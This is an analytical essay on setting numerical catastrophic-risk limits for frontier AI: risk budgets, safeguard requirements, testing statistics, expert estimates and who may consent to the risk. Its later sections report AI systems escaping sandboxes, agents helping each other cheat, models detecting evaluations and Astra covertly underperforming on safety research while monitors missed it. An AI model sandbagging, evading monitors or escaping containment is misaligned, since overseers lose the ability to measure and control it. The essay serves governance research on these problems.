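Even so, a number chosen in advance keeps a company from looking at a risk estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. It also lets the company compare dangers in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting an equally serious biological risk.

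The same number gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, much as JPMorgan's traders welcomed a model that halved their measured risk. The estimates are so uncertain that a company could get the answer it wants without saying anything clearly false. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge different steps toward a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the total risk estimate.

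### From a tolerance to a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such a number into something engineers can measure. The paper comes from SaferAI, a research group that applies the methods of older industries to AI. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It would then choose a *key risk indicator*, which shows how dangerous a model could be, such as its score on a hacking test. It would also choose a *key control indicator*, which shows how well a safeguard works. A higher score on the hacking test would require a better safeguard.

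Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of 2 in 100,000 that its model helps someone kill thousands of people. Its analysts estimate that two groups a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack. They think that without safeguards, the model would let 1 in 50 of these groups carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise manage, and that 1 in 10 of those attacks would kill thousands.

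risk without safeguards = 2 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 4 in 1,000 per year

Reducing the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 100,000 requires safeguards that fail against no more than 1 group in 200. If a more capable model would help 1 group in 10 instead of 1 in 50, the safeguards may fail against no more than 1 in 1,000. Once the developer has set its risk tolerance and measured the model's ability, it can calculate how good the safeguards must be. If it can't build safeguards that good, it has to hold the model back or admit that it is accepting more risk.

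In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say how likely such harm could be before it would stop. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of attack, but no figure for loss of control. No company set a numerical limit, like the 1 in 200 above, on how often users may get around its safeguards.

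The overall percentages deserve some caution because SaferAI's researchers devised the scoring standard themselves and assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since. The finding that probabilities are missing is more solid, because any reader can check the documents for them.

### Component budgets and safety buffers

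Two proposals from 2026 try to make such limits work while a model is in use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system's risk budget among its data, its hardware and its model:

total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

Software would monitor the system's inputs and outputs, estimate which component is causing problems, and restrict that component. Suppose the total risk budget is 10 units, with 3 for data, 2 for hardware and 5 for the model. If the estimated risks are 1, 2 and 6, the total of 9 is within the budget, but the software would still restrict the model because it has exceeded its own share.

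Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that nobody can observe the true risks. Their mathematical guarantees hold only if the software's estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. There is no record of catastrophes to calibrate against. Their basic version also leaves out human oversight and the way AI systems affect each other, so it would not have accounted for about 1,200 OpenAI agents helping each other cheat.

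*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that AI developers would need stronger safeguards for riskier models, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier investments. The requirements would depend on three measures rather than on an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

| Measure | How Mehta would calculate it |
|---|---|
| Compute at risk | Training compute × how independently the model acts × how many systems and people it can reach |
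| Red-team hours | Hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and their access to it |
| Robustness score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure |

An hour of testing with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, but an hour with only ordinary user access counts as 0.2 hours, so a thousand hours of testing by independent outsiders with ordinary access would count as 200. A developer with poor results might have to isolate the model, remove some of its tools, deploy it more slowly or pay for an independent audit. Requirements would also tighten for all developers when the whole industry was advancing quickly, which is when competition makes caution hardest.

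Mehta's proposal covers models that companies use internally, which many laws don't cover. But the first measure multiplies its three factors, so a powerful model in a sandbox would score almost zero. Mehta adds a small minimum for this reason. OpenAI's July test suggests that this minimum shouldn't be too small, since the models in that test escaped their sandboxes.

The comparison with banks is also limited because a bank's capital can cover a loss after it happens, while hours of testing can't. And a developer could meet every requirement without anyone knowing whether the remaining chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

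### Five in a million

Suppose a regulator did choose a number, and decided that frontier AI may cause a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. If there are five developers and each releases four models a year, an equal division gives

risk per release = 1/10,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = 5 in a million

Each developer would get a risk budget of 20 in a million a year, the same as the 2 in 100,000 in the attack example. But that budget would have to cover every kind of catastrophe, so less would be left for any one kind of attack.

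Equal shares are simple but would soon cause disputes. If a sixth developer started up, the others would have to give up part of their shares, or the total would rise to 1.2 in 10,000. A company that releases eight small updates would be allowed half as much risk per update as one that releases four large ones, so it might combine its updates, although small changes are easier to test and undo.

A budget per release would also miss some of the danger. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. To account for such models, the regulator would have to reserve part of the budget for training and testing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model, which comes with each advance, from the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with every month. A fixed amount per release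 has to cover both, even though a released model sometimes stays in use for years.

### The rule of three

A developer might try to show by testing that a model is within its limit of 5 in a million. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, there must be enough trials that a model with exactly that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

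e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

By the statisticians' rule of three, a developer needs about 600,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5 in a million. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 950,000 in total.

The rule is quite practical for safeguards, because a filter can fail in a test without hurting anyone. To show that its filters let through fewer than 1 attack in 200, a developer needs 600 attempted attacks that all fail, which is manageable.

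The limit of 5 in a million is different because it applies to the whole life of a release. A representative trial would require releasing a model to the public and waiting to see whether a catastrophe follows. At 20 releases a year, 600,000 trials would take 30,000 years.

Testing single requests instead doesn't help. If a model answers a billion requests in its lifetime and each carries the same independent risk, the limit per request is 5 in a million billion. By the rule of three, showing that a model meets this limit would take 600 trillion trials without a failure.

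### What more trials can't fix

Developers can't directly measure how often a catastrophe would happen, so they test for related behavior, such as whether a model will answer questions about weapons or try to leave its sandbox. Someone then has to judge how often that behavior would lead to mass deaths, because the tests can't measure that, however many are run.

Each new model also makes the earlier trials less relevant. Engineers can rely on decades of records for emergency generators because new generators are much like old ones. But a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and those abilities most need testing.

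Attackers also make the trials less informative, because the calculation assumed that each attempt was independent, and attackers learn from each other. Suppose the filters have stopped all of 600 attempts, and then one user finds a way around them and posts it online. The failure rate for users who copy the method will be nearly 100%.

Some failures also go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes failure budgets for AI applications, with stricter ones for more important decisions. In about 19 of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify (53%), the monitoring in place showed nothing wrong, so a budget based on it would have counted no failure. These incidents aren't a random sample, so the share among all incidents could be quite different.

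A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested far more often than the company's previous model, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this limited what its test results could show.

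A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. But if only the 4% of trials in which it didn't suspect a test resembled ordinary use, a developer would need 15 million trials to get 600,000 useful ones. If a model always behaved well when it recognized a test, repeating the test would only make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Models can also hide their abilities. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that Astra had also held back without such instructions, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented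 the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research.

That experiment compared types of work, so it doesn't prove that Astra hides dangerous abilities from testers. But it does weaken the case Koessler and colleagues made in 2024 for relying mainly on capability thresholds. They argued that developers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than its risk. Abilities are probably still the more reliable of the two to measure, but by a smaller margin.

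### Asking experts instead

If trials can't establish the probability, experts have to estimate it. They usually do better with a causal model like the one for the attack, because they can answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. They can base some of those answers on evidence, such as how many groups have tried to build a weapon.

Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own. One of their example questions is which hacking task a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. An answer would connect the estimate to a test the developer can run.

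However, small disagreements about the estimates multiply. In the attack example, the analysts estimated the number of groups, the share of those groups that the model would help to succeed, and the share of attacks that would kill thousands. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, their product could be up to 27 times too high or too low, while the developer's tolerance would still be 2 in 100,000.

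| Analysts' estimates | Yearly risk without safeguards | Safeguards may fail against |
|---|---|---|
| All three a third as high | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1 group in 7 |
| As before | 4 in 1,000 | 1 group in 200 |
| All three times as high | About 1 in 9 | 1 group in 5,400 |

The answer to any of these questions could easily be off by a factor of three. Together, such errors are enough to change the required safeguards from ones that most developers could build to ones that perhaps none could. The causal model is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If they disagree mostly about how many groups will try, for example, intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range of estimates.

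Experts don't even agree on what steps would lead to a loss of control. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, uses a 75% chance of an AI takeover in the worked example in its set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. That figure is for an unregulated 18-month advance from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything.

Another paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers starting risks of 75% and 25%. Devoting more computing power to safety lowers them to 51% and 14%, respectively. Gan stresses that these results depend on judgments about risk and are not estimated probabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its 75% from the same example and gives a similar warning. By November 2026, at least three economics papers had built on a figure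 that the AI Futures Project had offered "for the sake of example." Readers who see the figure repeatedly may overestimate the evidence for it.

A regulator also has to decide how to combine the estimates. Suppose three assessors put the risk of a release at 1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, and the limit is 0.1%. The developer must stop if the regulator uses the average, about 0.34%, but may go ahead if it uses the median, 0.01%. The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average, which gives most of the influence to the most worried assessor. This seems prudent when the harm is irreversible, but the developer then knows which assessor to pressure. The group expects developers to press assessors for lower figures and doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

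Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using AI for much of the risk forecasting. Independent AI systems with access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes would estimate the probability of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. High probabilities would trigger regulation before a test or an accident revealed the danger.

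Such forecasters could work continuously, and people could check how accurate the forecasts are for more common events, such as break-ins. But a forecaster that is accurate about events with a 5% chance may still be unable to tell a 5-in-a-million chance from a 500-in-a-million chance. The forecasters would also be built on frontier models, which may have goals that lead them to give misleading answers.

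### When nobody can refill the budget

A developer could not spend catastrophic risk like an error budget, even with a perfectly accurate estimate of it. If each release has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 50 releases | Chance of surviving 500 releases |
|---|---|---|
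| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 5 in a million | 99.98% | 99.75% |

At 20 releases a year, 50 releases take two and a half years and 500 take 25 years. If everyone accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe with each release, there is about a 40% chance of a catastrophe within two and a half years. Someone deciding about a single release may still find 1% tolerable, especially if the model could do a lot of good.

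A team at a web company gets a new error budget each month, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody to start again with a new one. A record of safe releases also doesn't entitle a developer to take more risk. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that the first ten will all go well, and the eleventh will still carry a 1% risk.

Any constant risk leads to ruin if people take it often enough. For developers to have a good chance of avoiding ruin indefinitely, the risk would have to fall quickly from one release to the next. If the first release carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2%. A budget for irreversible harm should therefore shrink over time, whereas an error budget resets to the same size each period.

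A monthly limit has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company might have to keep its existential risk below about 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk for 18 months would have a combined risk of

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

which is close to the group's target of around 40%. But if the rule slowed development so that the dangerous period lasted 30 months, and the companies stayed at 1%, the combined risk would be 60%. Slowing down helps only if the companies use the time to bring the monthly risk well below the limit. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the total for the whole period.

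The AI Futures Project calls 1% a month enormously high compared with the limits in aviation. It chose the figure because the United States might achieve it alone while staying ahead of China, not because it considered that level of risk safe.

Even this limit might be impossible to keep. Gan models a similar monthly limit together with a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. Under both rules, development can last at most 30 months. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without new safety research. Research that used all of a company's computing power would halve the danger about every three months, so getting below the limit would take at least 17 months.

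If safety research turned out to be half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its two promises. The regulator has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive the research will be. Anthropic faced much the same choice when it dropped its promise to pause.

### A limit or a license?

Supporters of numerical limits can accept all of this and still want the numbers. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer chooses a tolerance for risk whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough. If it doesn't state that tolerance, people outside the company can't see it or object to it. Once the AI Futures Project wrote down 1% a month, anyone could compare it with aviation's one in a billion per flight hour and ask why AI should be allowed to be so much more dangerous. A published number would also make it obvious when a company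 loosened its standards.

Even rough estimates can show that some safeguards are inadequate. The estimates in the attack example differ by a factor of about 700, but even under the most optimistic ones, safeguards can fail against no more than 1 group in 7. A developer whose filters stopped only half of serious attempts would exceed its limit under all of them.

A company may treat a numerical limit as permission to take any risk below it. If it estimates a risk of 4 in a million against a limit of 5 in a million, it can say that it has complied and needn't do more, although a slightly different analysis might have given 100 in a million. With an error budget, engineers are even supposed to use up what is left. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count only the risk they add to a baseline of what competitors will do anyway, each can behave recklessly because it expects the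 others to.

Many industries deal with part of this problem by using two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. If the risk is between the two, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. For the annual risk of killing a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator sets these limits at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

For frontier AI, it would be safer to use a numerical limit only as a veto. If credible outside assessors put the risk above the limit, the developer would have to wait. If they put it below, the model would still have to pass its capability tests and have working safeguards before release. This is stricter than what Koessler and colleagues recommend, since they would let a company go ahead despite a high estimate if it had good reasons. Overly pessimistic assessors would sometimes delay a safe model, but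 that is better than risking a catastrophe that can't be undone.

### Who may accept the risk

Some risks are acceptable because the people exposed to them have agreed to take them. A test pilot, for example, can weigh the danger against the pay and decline to fly. Nobody can ask eight billion people to consent to each new model, and even people who never use AI would be exposed to the risk.

Regulators have sometimes used the risks people already take, such as driving, to estimate how much risk the public will accept. The comparison is poor for AI, because drivers get something in return and can stop driving. Another approach is to allow more risk when an activity has large benefits. AI might well have enormous benefits, including new medicines, but the investors who gain most from an early release bear only a tiny part of the risk.

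The tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year is very lax by the standards of other industries. Many regulators allow an activity to impose at most a 1 in a million chance of death per year on any one person. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person would face 100 times that limit, and the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If the regulator tightened the tolerance to 1 in a million, each release's share would be 5 in 100 million, and the rule of three would require 60 million clean trials.

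Koessler's and Campos's groups both think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance, because they have more legitimacy than companies. Campos and colleagues add that the process should be democratic. In aviation, the government sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, not the manufacturers. Until regulators do this for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances and consult the public about them. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought such advice.

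A national regulator would be an improvement, but it answers only to its own citizens. Under the monthly risk limit that the AI Futures Project proposes, the US government would decide how much extinction risk its companies may impose on people in Brazil or Indonesia, who can't vote it out. This is a strong argument for setting the limit by international agreement, which the group also prefers. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since a single person could then block any power plant or new medicine.

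Oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, who have little choice about being exposed. Nobody can move away from a worldwide catastrophe, so the same reasoning would support a stricter limit for frontier AI than for an oil terminal.
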